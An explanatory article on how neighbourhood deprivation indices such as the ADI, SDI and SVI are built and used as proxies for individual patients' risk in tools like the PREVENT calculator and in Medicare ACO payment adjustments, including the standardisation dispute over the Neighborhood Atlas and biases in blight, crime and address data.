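# Neighbourhood deprivation indices as proxies for individual health risk, and the fairness critiques

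## Neighbourhood indices and the step from place to person

A neighbourhood deprivation index, or area-based index, is one number that summarises social or physical conditions in a small area and applies to everyone who lives there. Most combine census figures on topics such as poverty, schooling, jobs and housing. Public health researchers built the early indices to compare places. Health systems now also apply them to individual patients. Software looks up the score for the address or ZIP code in a patient's medical record and includes it in an estimate of that patient's risk of illness or need for help.

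The American Heart Association's PREVENT calculator estimates the chance that an adult aged 30 to 79 with no history of cardiovascular disease will develop it within 10 or 30 years. A doctor might use it for a 50-year-old woman whose record holds her blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and ZIP code, but nothing about her income, food or housing. The doctor can get an estimate without the ZIP code. If the doctor enters it, the calculator converts it to a value on the Social Deprivation Index (SDI), a US index of area disadvantage. The American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions* describes the SDI as an optional input that can "further personalize the risk estimate". Some clinics don't need to enter the ZIP code by hand, because the record system described in Elation Health's *PREVENT Calculator* takes it from the chart.

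The adjustment for neighbourhood deprivation is small for most 50-year-olds. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, held every other input at the population average and moved the Social Deprivation Index from the least deprived tenth of areas to the most deprived. A 50-year-old woman's ten-year risk rose from 1.6% to 2.0%, and a man's from 2.5% to 3.3%. Varying blood pressure across its range changed the woman's risk from 1.4% to 8.2%. The ZIP code matters most for patients near a treatment threshold, because it could move them across it. Current US guidance recommends drugs for mild hypertension straight away at a ten-year risk of 7.5% or more, and below that only after three to six months of lifestyle changes have failed.

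Her next-door neighbour, with identical clinical results and five times the income, would receive the same adjustment. A woman in Fajardo, Puerto Rico, would receive no adjustment because her ZIP code has no SDI value, so the software described in r-universe's *An Implementation of the AHA PREVENT Equations* (2024) would use the equations that omit the SDI.

### Proxies, labels and census units

The SDI serves here as a proxy, a measured quantity used in place of one that is missing or that the developer may not use. Developers usually need a proxy because social data are missing. In *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression*, Ma, Horvath and colleagues (2025) list the scarcity of detailed socioeconomic information among the obstacles to such models, and they used records from a North Carolina birth centre to test whether linked census tract data could help. Policy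 in the United States has recently made patients' social data harder to obtain. According to *Neighborhood- and Patient-Level Socioecological Determinants of Health Assessed Before Major Surgery*, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services in March 2025 withdrew its endorsement of assessing patients' own social circumstances.

PREVENT and the depression model are predictive models, which are formulas that developers fit to the records of past patients and then apply to new ones. A model's label is the recorded outcome it is fitted to predict. For PREVENT, the label is a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. A label can differ a good deal from the outcome that matters. Ma and colleagues tried seven definitions of postpartum depression. They found it in 9.9% of 12,284 women when they used only the specific diagnosis code, and in 22.1% of 8,994 women when they also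 counted high scores on two screening questionnaires.

The size of the area matters too. In the United States, the small units are the census block group, which generally holds 300 to 3,000 people, and the census tract, with 2,500 to 8,000, according to *Use Of Area-Based Socioeconomic Deprivation Indices* (Trinidad, Brokamp and colleagues, 2022). The Census Bureau draws tracts to be as uniform as possible in population, economic status and living conditions. ZIP codes, which exist to deliver mail, are usually larger and more mixed, and the same paper notes that a link between deprivation and illness at tract level can disappear at ZIP code level. Index publishers use the census's approximation of ZIP codes, the ZIP Code Tabulation Area. The Robert Graham Center's *Social deprivation index (SDI)* (2018) supplies scores for these areas, most recently from survey data for 2018 to 2022. The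 woman's heart-risk estimate is therefore based on the coarsest of the common units.

### Three uses of the same number

Some users of an index make decisions about places. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan consulted the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for disaster planning, when deciding how to distribute vaccines. An area's average is the right kind of information for deciding where to send doses, because a few wealthy residents in a poor tract do little harm to the plan.

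Payers use indices to adjust what they pay doctors and hospitals. Britain and New Zealand have directed more money to practices whose patients live in deprived areas. In the United States, Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, count seven states that adjust payments using area data combined with individual data from medical records. An insurer paying a clinic for 5,000 patients needs the average across the list to be about right, but can tolerate errors for individual patients. Patients who are poorer than their neighbours partly offset those who are richer, unless the clinic's patients are untypical of their areas.

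More precise location data still helps when measuring deprivation for a whole general practice. Strong, Maheswaran and Pearson (2006), in *A comparison of methods for calculating general practice level socioeconomic deprivation*, studied 38 practices in Rotherham, England. Death rates correlated at 0.66 with a deprivation score averaged over patients' home areas and at 0.50 with the score for the surgery's address, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

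Errors about individuals can cancel out when a neighbourhood index is used to distribute vaccines or payments across many people, but not when it is used to infer whether one patient has trouble affording food. Evidence that an index distributes vaccines or payments well therefore does not show that it estimates one person's risk well, even when the index and the data are the same.

### The ecological fallacy

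The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. The error can be large even with ordinary numbers, as in a made-up town of 100,000 people divided into 20 tracts of 5,000. In the four poorest tracts 30% of residents are poor, and in the other sixteen 10% are.

| | Residents | Poor | Not poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four poorest tracts | 20,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
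| Sixteen other tracts | 80,000 | 8,000 | 72,000 |
| Whole town | 100,000 | 14,000 | 86,000 |

A resident of the poorest tracts is three times as likely to be poor as a resident of the others, so the index is informative. But 8,000 of the town's 14,000 poor people (57%) live outside the poorest tracts. A tool that treated everyone inside those tracts as poor would be wrong about 14,000 of the 20,000 people it flagged. The index ranks the tracts correctly, and the error comes from reading a tract's rank as a fact about a resident.

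W. S. Robinson showed that a correlation between two variables can be much weaker among individuals than among areas, and can even change sign, as Zelenina, Shalnova and colleagues (2022) note in *Classification of Deprivation Indices That Applied to Detect Health Inequality*. Statistical offices reduce this problem by drawing small, fairly uniform areas. England's standard unit holds 1,000 to 3,000 people, and France's about 2,000. People within these areas still differ, though less than in larger ones.

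Jefferson Health, a hospital group centred on Philadelphia, calculates each patient's SVI from their address and also asks patients about individual social risk, meaning their own needs and hardships. Beachy, Rising and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Jefferson health-related social needs screener*, analysed 302,929 adults. A third lived in areas in the upper half of the vulnerability scale, but no more than 5.9% of patients answered "yes" to any one of the eight screening questions. The two figures measure different things, since a high SVI does not imply that any given resident has an unmet need, and people may also under-report hardship to a nurse. The question about safety originally asked about "where you currently live", which many patients took to mean their neighbourhood, so staff reworded it to ask about the home.

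### Contextual and compositional effects

An index that is only a loose guide to a person's circumstances is not necessarily a poor guide to their health, and much of the dispute is about why.

One area can have more illness than another because its residents are older, poorer or more likely to smoke, and would be just as ill anywhere else. Epidemiologists call this a compositional effect. Living in the area can also harm residents' health, through bad air, distant clinics or a lack of safe places to walk, which is called a contextual effect. To look for contextual effects, researchers compare people who are similar in income, education and age but live in different areas. Any remaining difference in health may be contextual, but it may also reflect a personal characteristic that nobody recorded.

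There is evidence that both area and individual circumstances influence health. Strong and colleagues cite a Scottish study in which area deprivation and a person's own social class were each separately associated with risk. In England and Wales, *Describing socio-economic variation in life expectancy* found that gaps between people grouped by their own education, occupation or wage were about as large as those between deprived and affluent areas. It concluded that individual factors matter at least as much as area ones, and that analyses should ideally include both.

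Now suppose that in the made-up town 16% of people in the four poorest tracts have diabetes and 8% of people elsewhere do, whether or not they are poor. The rate is then 11.4% among poor residents and 9.3% among everyone else, which is a much smaller gap than the one between the four poorest tracts and the rest. So although the index missed 57% of the poor and is a bad proxy for income, it predicts diabetes far better than a person's own poverty does.

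The same numbers would arise if the place had no effect and the residents of those four tracts shared some unrecorded history, such as decades of low pay that a single year's income does not capture. Which explanation is right does not matter for prediction, but it matters for choosing interventions, because cleaner air or a new clinic would lower diabetes in the town only if the place is part of the cause.

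This pattern is milder in real data. Limburg and colleagues compared eight area indices with individual education, household poverty and occupation among more than 2.8 million US primary care patients. The area and individual measures correlated at only 0.11 to 0.33, so even the closest pair shared about a ninth of their variation. But the area measures were generally stronger predictors of high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease, while education and poverty were stronger predictors of death. Limburg and colleagues tested each measure in its own model, adjusting for age, race and ethnicity, gender and rurality. Their comparison therefore does not show whether an index would improve a tool like PREVENT, which already uses blood pressure and kidney function.

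### How the indices reached the clinic

British researchers built the indices that later ones followed. The sociologist Peter Townsend had argued that deprivation is relative, meaning that people are deprived when they lack the resources for the diet, activities and amenities customary in their own society. In the 1980s his index measured the material side of this with census figures such as unemployment, car ownership and home ownership, to test the link between deprivation and health. The Carstairs index mixed material and social characteristics. The Jarman index had the more practical aim of gauging demand on family doctors. Zelenina and colleagues recount that the UK health department used it to pay more to doctors in deprived areas, an early official use of a deprivation index.

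In the United States, health surveys and records often lacked income, so researchers commonly used the median income of a person's ZIP code in place of the person's own. Geronimus, Bound and Neidert (1995) examined this practice in *On the Validity of Using Census Geocode Characteristics*, when few had tested it. They found that the area figures tended to exaggerate the effect of the individual characteristic they replaced. The figures were also worse at controlling for confounding, the distortion that arises when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. The exaggeration makes sense if a ZIP code's income reflects schools, housing and neighbours as well as the person's pay.

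Gophal Singh published a US index of area deprivation in 2003 and used it to show that the gap in death rates between deprived and affluent areas had widened between 1969 and 1998. In 2018 Kind and Buckingham introduced the Neighborhood Atlas, which made a version of the Area Deprivation Index (ADI) easy for anyone to look up. The Atlas version treats its inputs differently from Singh's, which affects which areas count as deprived. In 2022 Trinidad and colleagues counted fifteen such indices in common use in American health research.

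Testing of area measures lagged behind their use. In *Comparisons of individual and area level socioeconomic status* (2021), Moss, Johnson and colleagues reported that no national study had yet examined how well these measures approximate individual status, and did so with about 3.47 million people. PREVENT followed in 2023, and American guidelines for blood pressure and cholesterol adopted it in 2025 and 2026.

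### The critiques and the defence

Critics object that an address can bring race into a score that leaves race out, because policies such as redlining (the denial of credit to Black neighbourhoods) helped determine who lives where. They also object that a score on a person's record can stigmatise or penalise that person for conditions they did not create, and that scoring people by neighbourhood overlooks those in hardship who live in comfortable areas, as most poor people in the made-up town do.

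Defenders of area data argue that they are cheap, available for most patients, and sometimes better than a person's own income at predicting illness, so a score without them can underestimate risk among the people who most need treatment. *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores* makes this argument for heart disease and warns that omitting deprivation may widen existing inequalities. Scotland's ASSIGN score includes it. Limburg and colleagues respond to the criticism about blame by arguing that area measures place the source of risk in a person's surroundings instead of in the person. That view is easier to accept when a high score leads to earlier treatment than when it leads to a higher price or a refusal.

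## How deprivation, blight, crime and walkability are measured

Three indices common in American health care, the Area Deprivation Index (ADI), the Social Deprivation Index (SDI) and the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI), all use the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The survey covers only a sample of households, so index builders pool five years of answers to get usable figures for small areas. They then put percentages and dollar amounts on a common scale, give each a weight, add them up and rank the areas. The widely used Neighborhood Atlas version of the ADI skips the common scale, so it ranks some of the poorest parts of New York City among the least deprived places in the country.

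### From census figures to a rank

The SDI has the fewest inputs. The Robert Graham Center, the family medicine research group that publishes it, started with 14 candidate measures and converted each to a centile, which put them all on the same scale of 100. It then used factor analysis, a method that looks for one hidden quantity behind several related measures, to calculate each candidate's loading, or how closely it follows that quantity. The Center kept only measures with loadings above 0.60, which removed the share of Black residents and the share of people in high-need age groups. The seven that remain are the percentages of people in poverty, adults with less than 12 years of schooling, working-age adults without a job, single-parent families, renting households, overcrowded homes and households without a car. The Center weights the seven using their loadings, adds them and ranks the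 areas from 1 to 100. Its formula counts everyone aged 16 to 64 who is outside the labour force as non-employed, including students and full-time parents, so a neighbourhood near a university can appear to lack jobs.

The SVI uses no statistical weights. It ranks every area on each of 16 items, adds the ranks, and ranks the sums (Franchi, Barreto and colleagues, 2024, *A Comparative Assessment of Measures of Area-Level Socio-Economic Status*). The items include the shares of elderly people, children, minority residents and people who speak little English. These help in planning an evacuation, the index's original purpose. But a tract can reach a high SVI because many residents are old and speak little English, without being especially poor. Franchi and colleagues think these four items do not belong in a measure of socioeconomic status, and also built a version without them.

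Gopal Singh's ADI is the largest of the three. According to Stanford's *Reproducible Area Deprivation Index (ReADI)*, a guide to a corrected version, Singh tested 21 indicators on 1990 census data and kept the 17 with loadings of at least 0.45. They include family income, two poverty rates, schooling, unemployment, home values, rents, mortgage payments, and the shares of homes without plumbing or a phone. An area's score is the sum of the indicators, each multiplied by a weight that is positive for signs of hardship and negative for signs of advantage. Ignoring sign, the weights range from 0.051 for the share of homes with incomplete plumbing to 0.104 for the share of people below 150% of the poverty line.

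| | ADI (Neighborhood Atlas) | SDI | SVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 17 | 7 | 16 |
| Common scale | None | Centiles | Percentile ranks |
| Weights | From 1990 census data | Re-estimated for each release | Equal |
| Smallest area | Block group | Census tract | Census tract |

The weights in the ADI and SDI come from how the inputs vary together from place to place, not from health data. An input that closely tracks the others can therefore have a large weight even if it has little to do with illness. A single score also leaves out much of the variation in the inputs. When Chen and Hammill (2026) re-estimated the ADI in *Revisiting the Area Deprivation Index*, one factor explained 46% of the variation in the 17 inputs across census tracts.

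The uses of each index depend on the size of the areas it covers. The Neighborhood Atlas publishes ADI scores only for block groups, and according to its website, linking them to five-digit ZIP codes or census tracts "is not a validated approach". The SDI is available by ZIP code, which suits calculators like PREVENT that use nothing finer. Some patients have no ADI because the Atlas suppresses scores for certain block groups, including those with fewer than 100 people and those where more than a third of residents live in group quarters, such as nursing homes or student halls (map notes in Powell, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Policy Changes for Adjusting Payment to Address Health Disparities*).

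### What happens without a common scale

Suppose an index weights three inputs equally. Area A is a poor city district where residents own few homes, but those homes are expensive. Area B is a small town with modest incomes and cheap houses.

| | Area A | Area B | Mean of all areas | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $55,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Home value | $500,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
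| Poverty | 25% | 12% | 13% | 8 points |

Poverty adds to the deprivation score, while income and home value subtract from it. With the raw figures, A scores 25 − 40,000 − 500,000 = −539,975, and B scores 12 − 55,000 − 120,000 = −174,988. B counts as more deprived because its score is about 365,000 higher. A's poverty figure is more than twice B's, but that difference changes the gap by only 13 points.

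Standardising an input means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely areas spread around the mean. The result is a number of standard deviations, whatever the original unit. Area A's income is one standard deviation below the mean, which adds 1 to its deprivation score. Its home value is one standard deviation above the mean, which subtracts 1, and its poverty rate adds 1.5, for a total of 1.5. Area B gets 0.5 for income, 0.9 for home value and −0.125 for poverty, a total of about 1.3, so A is now the more deprived.

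The margin is narrow because A's home prices lower its deprivation score. Without home value, A would score 2.5 and B about 0.4. Standardising puts the variables on a common scale, but an index builder still has to decide whether expensive houses are a sign of advantage in a district where most people rent.

### The dispute over the Neighborhood Atlas

In May 2023, Edward Hannan, Yifeng Wu and Kimberly Cozzens of the University at Albany reported that parts of downstate New York with high poverty, high unemployment and little schooling had very low scores on the Area Deprivation Index (ADI). In UAlbany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed* (2023), Hannan attributes these scores to home values running to hundreds of thousands of dollars while other inputs range from zero to one. The correlation between ADI rank and home value in the state was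 98%. The team found similar patterns in California and Vermont, but said the problems were "not fatal flaws" and that researchers could work around them.

They also raised objections that standardising would not resolve. A $200,000 home means something different in New York City than in upstate New York. Not owning a car may be a hardship in a rural area but not near a subway station. A sudden rise in local home prices doesn't make residents feel richer if work or family keeps them from moving.

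The Atlas team had not published enough detail to show whether it standardised the index's inputs, so Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, rebuilt the index from census data. He used the same 17 inputs and weights to make two versions, one with standardised inputs and one without. The unstandardised version correlated with the published ranks at more than 0.9999 and was never more than one percentile point away from them. The standardised version correlated with them at only 0.7245. Petterson worked at the Robert Graham Center, which publishes the rival SDI, but anyone can repeat his calculation with public data.

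Petterson also calculated how much each input contributes to the score, using input values at the 85th percentile of deprivation. The home value there was $96,800, which multiplied by its weight of −0.0688 gives −6,660. The poverty rate was 0.21, which multiplied by its weight of 0.0977 gives 0.02. Home value and income together made up 98.8% of the total, and the 13 inputs not measured in dollars made up less than 0.01%. An index built from income and home value alone reproduced the Atlas ranks almost exactly.

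The weight of those two inputs also varies by place. Each supplies about half of the score in the tenth of block groups where homes are cheapest relative to income, but home value supplies 88% in the tenth where homes are most expensive relative to income. The census records values only for owner-occupied homes and relies on the owners' estimates, so a few people's answers can decide the score in areas where most people rent. Petterson found an average margin of error of $105,418 on the home value in the tenth of block groups with the least home ownership.

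Ryan Powell, Anne Sheehy and Amy Kind, three members of the Wisconsin team that runs the Atlas, replied in July 2023. The team's Center for Health Disparities Research presents their article under the title *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool*. "Exposome" means everything in the environment that affects a person's biology. They argued that the index was validated because it had predicted health outcomes in many independent studies. In the passage that Petterson quotes, they wrote that critics' opinions "do not outweigh nearly 1000 peer reviewed scientific articles". The number is now above 2,500, according to the Atlas website.

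Petterson answered that almost any reasonable composite, and many single measures, would show similar associations, because signs of deprivation tend to occur together. He is right that counting successful studies cannot settle this, because each study shows that the Atlas index predicts an outcome better than nothing would, and few compare it with a correctly scaled version. A national association also doesn't guarantee that the index is accurate in a particular city. Respiratory Therapy, a trade magazine, reported a 2025 conference study in which the ADI classed a struggling San Francisco neighbourhood as highly advantaged. Its first author, Kathryn Sullivan, accepted that the ADI is well validated nationally but found it of limited use for her own hospital's patients.

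In July 2023 the Atlas team released version 4.0, which applies shrinkage, a technique that pulls unreliable small-area estimates toward more reliable ones. The team described the effect on rankings as very small, but Petterson found that 89.4% of block groups changed percentile and about a fifth moved by ten points or more. Version 4.0 still does not standardise the index's variables.

Two research groups have since published corrected versions of the index that anyone can use. *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices* (Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf, 2026) standardises the inputs, re-estimates the weights and updates outdated thresholds, such as replacing "less than nine years of education" with "no high school diploma". The resulting index differs from the Atlas version by at least 20 points in 26.2% of block groups. The Atlas version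 tends to overstate deprivation in the rural Midwest and understate it in cities. In census tracts where the two indices differ by 20 points or more, the corrected one explained about 6 percentage points more of the variation in life expectancy. Where they roughly agree, neither had a clear advantage. In the other corrected version, by Chen and Hammill, scores changed most in places with expensive homes but low employment and schooling. Gladish and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the Atlas version remained uncorrected.

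A developer who gets "the ADI" from a data vendor needs to know which version it is. In its summary of the comparison by Limburg and colleagues, the Census Bureau (2026) calls the ADI the most consistent predictor of poor health among eight indices, but it is referring to Singh's standardised ADI (ADI-GS), so a hospital can't infer much from that result about a tool built on the Atlas file. Someone with only the Atlas file can't correct it either, because the Atlas team releases ranks, not raw scores, as Rollings, Noppert and colleagues (2023) note in *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices*.

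### Medicare payments and the Community Deprivation Index

The dispute mattered most where payments depended on the ranks. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, pays some doctors and hospitals through accountable care organizations (ACOs), groups that are responsible for the cost and quality of care for a set of patients. Medicare gives each ACO a spending target, or benchmark, and lets it keep some or all of the savings if it spends less. Under the ACO REACH model, which began in 2023, Medicare raises the benchmark for ACOs with many patients who live in deprived areas or have low incomes, and can lower it for the others.

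In 2023 that adjustment combined the Atlas's national rank for a patient's area with whether the patient also had Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes, or a low-income drug subsidy. About 85% of patients in Medicare ACOs have neither, according to Powell and colleagues, so their adjustment depended entirely on their address. An ACO in the Bronx, where the average ADI was 27 out of 100, could lose money because of local home prices, even though few of its patients owned their homes.

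A separate programme, the Medicare Shared Savings Program, gives some ACOs advance payments that are larger when more of their patients live in block groups at or above the 85th ADI percentile. Petterson calculated which block groups would meet that threshold with and without standardising.

| Share of block groups at or above the 85th percentile | Atlas ADI | Standardised ADI |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | 0% | 16.0% |
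| California | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| Ohio | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Kansas | 30% | 13.2% |

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) changed the ACO REACH formula for 2024 to find more underserved people in places with a high cost of living, according to its *ACO REACH Model Performance Year 2024 (PY2024) Model Update*. It averaged each block group's national and state ADI ranks. Powell and colleagues found that this raised or lowered payments for 25.8% of block groups. Payments rose for 45% of block groups in California and fell for 60% in Mississippi and 74% in Puerto Rico. Nearly all block groups in the New York and Los Angeles areas rose in rank, while most in Chicago, Dallas and Houston fell.

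The Wisconsin team objected that these shifts were the opposite of what need would suggest, since Mississippi is much poorer than California. The objection is fair, because ranking within states makes the poorest states look average. It also leaves the fault in the index. Petterson found that within Washington, the Atlas ranks still followed home values almost exactly.

CMS then paid for a new index, which keeps most of the ADI's structure but makes four changes (Robst, Cogburn and colleagues, 2024, *The development of the Community Deprivation Index and its application*).

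- They standardised every input.
- They applied shrinkage, moving a block group's figure toward that of its census tract when the block group's own figure was unreliable.
- They re-estimated the weights on data for 2015 to 2019. The weight on incomplete plumbing fell from 0.051 to 0.022, and the weight on having no car from 0.069 to 0.049.
- They replaced telephones with high-speed internet, updated the income and education thresholds, and added the share of people without health insurance, making 18 inputs.

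Standardising moved 70.4% of block groups into a different tenth of the ranking, and 198 went from the least deprived tenth to the most deprived. The Bronx's score rose from 27 to 77, and Brooklyn's from 9 to 50. The score rose by more than 90 points in 43 block groups, where home values exceeded $1 million but only 1.5% of homes were owner-occupied, compared with 64.8% nationally. About 7% of the block groups in the bottom three tenths of the old ranking were in the top three tenths of the new one, which in ACO REACH would roughly mean raising a benchmark instead of lowering it.

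Robst and colleagues tested the new index by comparing it with other measures. Its correlation with the SVI was 0.85, compared with 0.53 for the ADI, but a closer match is to be expected because the SVI shares many of its inputs. Correlations with health outcomes improved less, from −0.65 to −0.67 for life expectancy and from 0.38 to 0.45 for emergency visits. The stronger argument for the new index is that a few expensive owner-occupied homes no longer determine the score of a district of poor renters.

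The Community Deprivation Index replaced the blended ADI in ACO REACH for 2025, as Policy & Medicine's *CMS Makes Changes to the ACO REACH Model for Performance Year 2025* (2024) reported in advance. CMS's *ACO REACH Model PY2025 Financial Operating Guide* has an appendix on the index and a section on a "population adjustment". CMS renamed the Shared Savings Program's "health equity benchmark adjustment" the "population adjustment", according to a CMS (2025) fact sheet. CMS's *ACO REACH Model Performance Year 2026 Model Update* lists no change to the deprivation adjustment, which suggests that it continued.

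The model covers 1.7 million patients in 74 ACOs, according to CSG Actuarial's *CMS Estimates 14.3M Medicare Beneficiaries are Enrolled in an ACO for 2026*. It ends on 31 December 2026, as Jones Day's *Take the LEAD* explains. Its successor, LEAD, runs from January 2027 to the end of 2036, according to CMS. LEAD's rules will determine whether an area's deprivation affects ACO payments during that period.

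### Walkability

The US Environmental Protection Agency's National Walkability Index scores every block group from 1 to 20. It combines the density of street intersections, the distance to the nearest public transport stop, the mix of types of employer, and the mix of jobs and homes. The agency sorts block groups into 20 equal bands on each input, which puts the inputs on a common scale. Intersections and transport each count for a third of the score, and the two mix measures for a sixth each. A block group in band 15 for intersections, 12 for transport, 9 for employer mix and 6 for jobs and homes would score 5 + 4 + 1.5 + 1 = 11.5, which the agency classes as above average.

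The index covers the street plan and what is nearby, but not pavements, lighting, hills, traffic speed or whether people feel safe outside. A district with a dense grid and broken pavements can therefore score as well as one in good repair. The transport input relies on timetable files published by operators, so a town whose bus company publishes none is scored as if it had no buses. Clinical tools that use both walkability and deprivation can also count the same fact twice in opposite directions, because few cars and a nearby subway often go together in a city, and the first raises a block group's deprivation score while the second raises its walkability.

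A high walkability score doesn't show whether a patient walks, because a wheelchair user and a marathon runner in the same building get the same score.

### Blight

Blight has no standard definition. Cities measure it using housing code violations, vacancy counts and parcel records, which are local government files on each plot of land that show things such as unpaid property tax, foreclosure and demolition orders. Because these records describe individual buildings, they suit tools that take a full address as input, such as a model built in Cincinnati.

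The number of properties counted as blighted can depend heavily on the definition of blight. Detroit's Blight Removal Task Force reported 84,641 blighted properties in 2014, after surveyors had visited nearly every parcel in the city. Only 40,077 of these were structures that met its definition of blight. The rest were 38,429 structures that showed signs of becoming blighted and 6,135 vacant lots that needed clearing.

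Vacancy figures often come from the US Postal Service, whose carriers mark an urban address as vacant when nobody has collected mail there for 90 days. If the address seems unlikely to come back into use, carriers can later move it to a separate category, which also includes homes still under construction. This can lower a street's vacancy rate as its empty houses decay.

Few cities survey every building as Detroit did. Most inspectors go where residents complain, so a count of code violations reflects residents' willingness to complain as well as the state of their homes. If two areas each had 200 unsafe homes, and residents reported 30% of them in one area and 10% in the other, the city would record 60 in the first and 20 in the second.

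Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2024), in *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing*, measured how readily different neighbourhoods report problems without inspecting anything. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there, so the speed at which further reports arrive shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report. They applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York City's parks department and more than 900,000 in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as others. In New York, reporting was faster where residents were richer, whiter and more likely to have a degree. These results may not apply to housing defects, which tenants who fear eviction have an extra reason not to report. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, found that low-income and minority neighbourhoods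 in Kansas City, Missouri, reported fewer street and nuisance problems and concentrated on serious ones.

Inspectors' choices add a second distortion, which can make recorded violations too high or too low. A city that sweeps a poor district street by street will record more violations there than in a similar district it inspects only after complaints. Robin Bartram, who studied Chicago's building inspectors for the book *Stacked Decks* (2022), found that they tended to go easy on struggling homeowners and to be strict with landlords, so two equally dilapidated houses could have different records because one had a tenant.

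### Crime

Crime scores usually start from police data. Analysts map reported crimes or arrests, count them by area and divide by the number of residents. The resulting rate is misleadingly high in shopping and nightlife districts, where many victims are visitors and few people live.

Victims don't report most crime to the police. In the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' large annual household survey, victims in recent years said they had reported fewer than half of violent crimes and roughly three in ten property crimes. If under-reporting were the same everywhere, it would not change how neighbourhoods rank, but reporting may depend on how much people trust the police, and the evidence on that is disputed. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) found that emergency calls in Milwaukee fell after newspapers exposed the police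 beating of Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (Zoorob, 2020) showed that this result disappeared when one unusual week at the end of the data was removed.

The evidence on arrests is firmer, especially for drug offences, which rarely have a victim who calls the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived in Oakland, California, and compared the result with police records. The estimated users were spread across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in a few mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. A patient's "drug crime" score built on those records would mostly measure where officers had been working. Police are less likely to miss killings, so killings are a better basis for comparing areas, but they are too rare to give a stable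 yearly rate for a single block group.

Even accurate crime counts describe a tract poorly, because crime clusters on particular streets. In the larger American cities that Weisburd (2015) examined in *The Law of Crime Concentration and the Criminology of Place*, about half of all crime occurred on around 5% of street segments (both sides of a street between two intersections). Two or three segments may account for a tract's high crime rate, but a tool that assigns scores by tract gives patients on the quiet segments the same score as those on the high-crime ones.

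## How an address becomes a patient's risk score

To turn an address into part of a risk score, software locates the address, finds the ZIP code, census tract or block group that contains it, and looks up that area's deprivation index. A model combines the index with clinical data to produce the score, which a doctor or a computer program compares with a threshold. An error at any step is hard to spot afterwards because the software still produces a plausible number.

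### Locating the patient

A medical record holds the address the patient gave at registration. A patient who has since moved keeps the index value of the old neighbourhood until someone updates the record. Some datasets hold no home address. *Area Deprivation and Social Vulnerability Are Associated with Pediatric Vision Screening Outcomes* (2026), a study of a mobile eye clinic in Orange County, California, used the address of each child's school to assign an ADI and an SVI.

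A post office box shows only where someone collects mail. A patient who rents a box in the next town may get that town's index value. Some patients with boxes get no value, because a ZIP area that contains only boxes has no residents for the census to survey. Maps in *Validating the Social Vulnerability Index for alternative geographies in the United States* (2025) leave such areas blank.

Homeless patients may give the address of a shelter, a relative or the hospital itself, and researchers often exclude these patients. *The Cost of Inequity*, a 2026 study of children's intensive care in Cincinnati, left out homeless children and children in state custody. Such exclusions remove some of the people with the greatest needs from the data developers use to build and test tools.

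A correct ZIP code can become invalid if a program stores it as a number. Codes in New England, New Jersey and Puerto Rico begin with zero, which the program drops, so Boston's 02118 becomes 2118. For this reason, the documentation for preventr, an open-source program that calculates PREVENT scores, tells users to enter the ZIP code as text (R-universe's *Package 'preventr'*).

Tools that use tracts or block groups need the full street address, which geocoding software converts into a point on a map. Many geocoding programs have only the range of house numbers on each block, so they estimate where along the block a house stands. Tract boundaries often run down the middle of a street, so a small error can put a house in the wrong tract.

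Matching an address to a single building fails more often than matching it to a census tract. In *Development of a multimodal geomarker pipeline* (2024), Manning, Duan and colleagues took the addresses of 55,684 admissions to Cincinnati Children's Hospital from the surrounding county and matched 97% to a tract but only 75% to a parcel of land. If the unmatched quarter differ from the rest, for example because families in apartment blocks write their addresses in more varied ways, a model built on parcels will be less reliable for them.

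Some researchers estimate a patient's tract when geocoding fails. *Population Estimates and Hypertension and Diabetes Prevalence*, a 2026 study of health records, used a government table that shows what share of each ZIP code's residents live in each tract. If 60% of a ZIP code's residents live in one tract and 40% in another, a patient from the second tract can easily end up with the first tract's index value.

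### ZIP codes and census tracts

Researchers with only ZIP codes can also average the index across tracts. *Association between social vulnerability index and cataract surgery care in medicare beneficiaries*, another 2026 study, gave each ZIP code the average SVI of its tracts, weighted by the number of homes in each, and then sorted patients into four groups by SVI. If 40% of a ZIP code's homes are in a tract with an SVI of 0.9 and 60% are in a tract with an SVI of 0.2, the average is 0.48. If the cut-offs were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, that average would put every resident in the second group, although the first tract's own score would put its residents in the fourth group and the second tract's would put its residents in the first.

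How often a patient's ZIP code and census tract give very different scores depends on the index and the city. Hogan, Grills and Hall (2026), in *The Child Opportunity Index and Pediatric Hospitalizations*, compared the two for an index of neighbourhood conditions that affect children, such as schools, pollution and family income. They studied 26,512 children's hospital admissions in two Midwestern metropolitan areas, all for conditions that good outpatient care can often control. In 8.1% of admissions, or about 2,150, the ZIP code and census tract scores were at least 40 percentiles apart in the national ranking.

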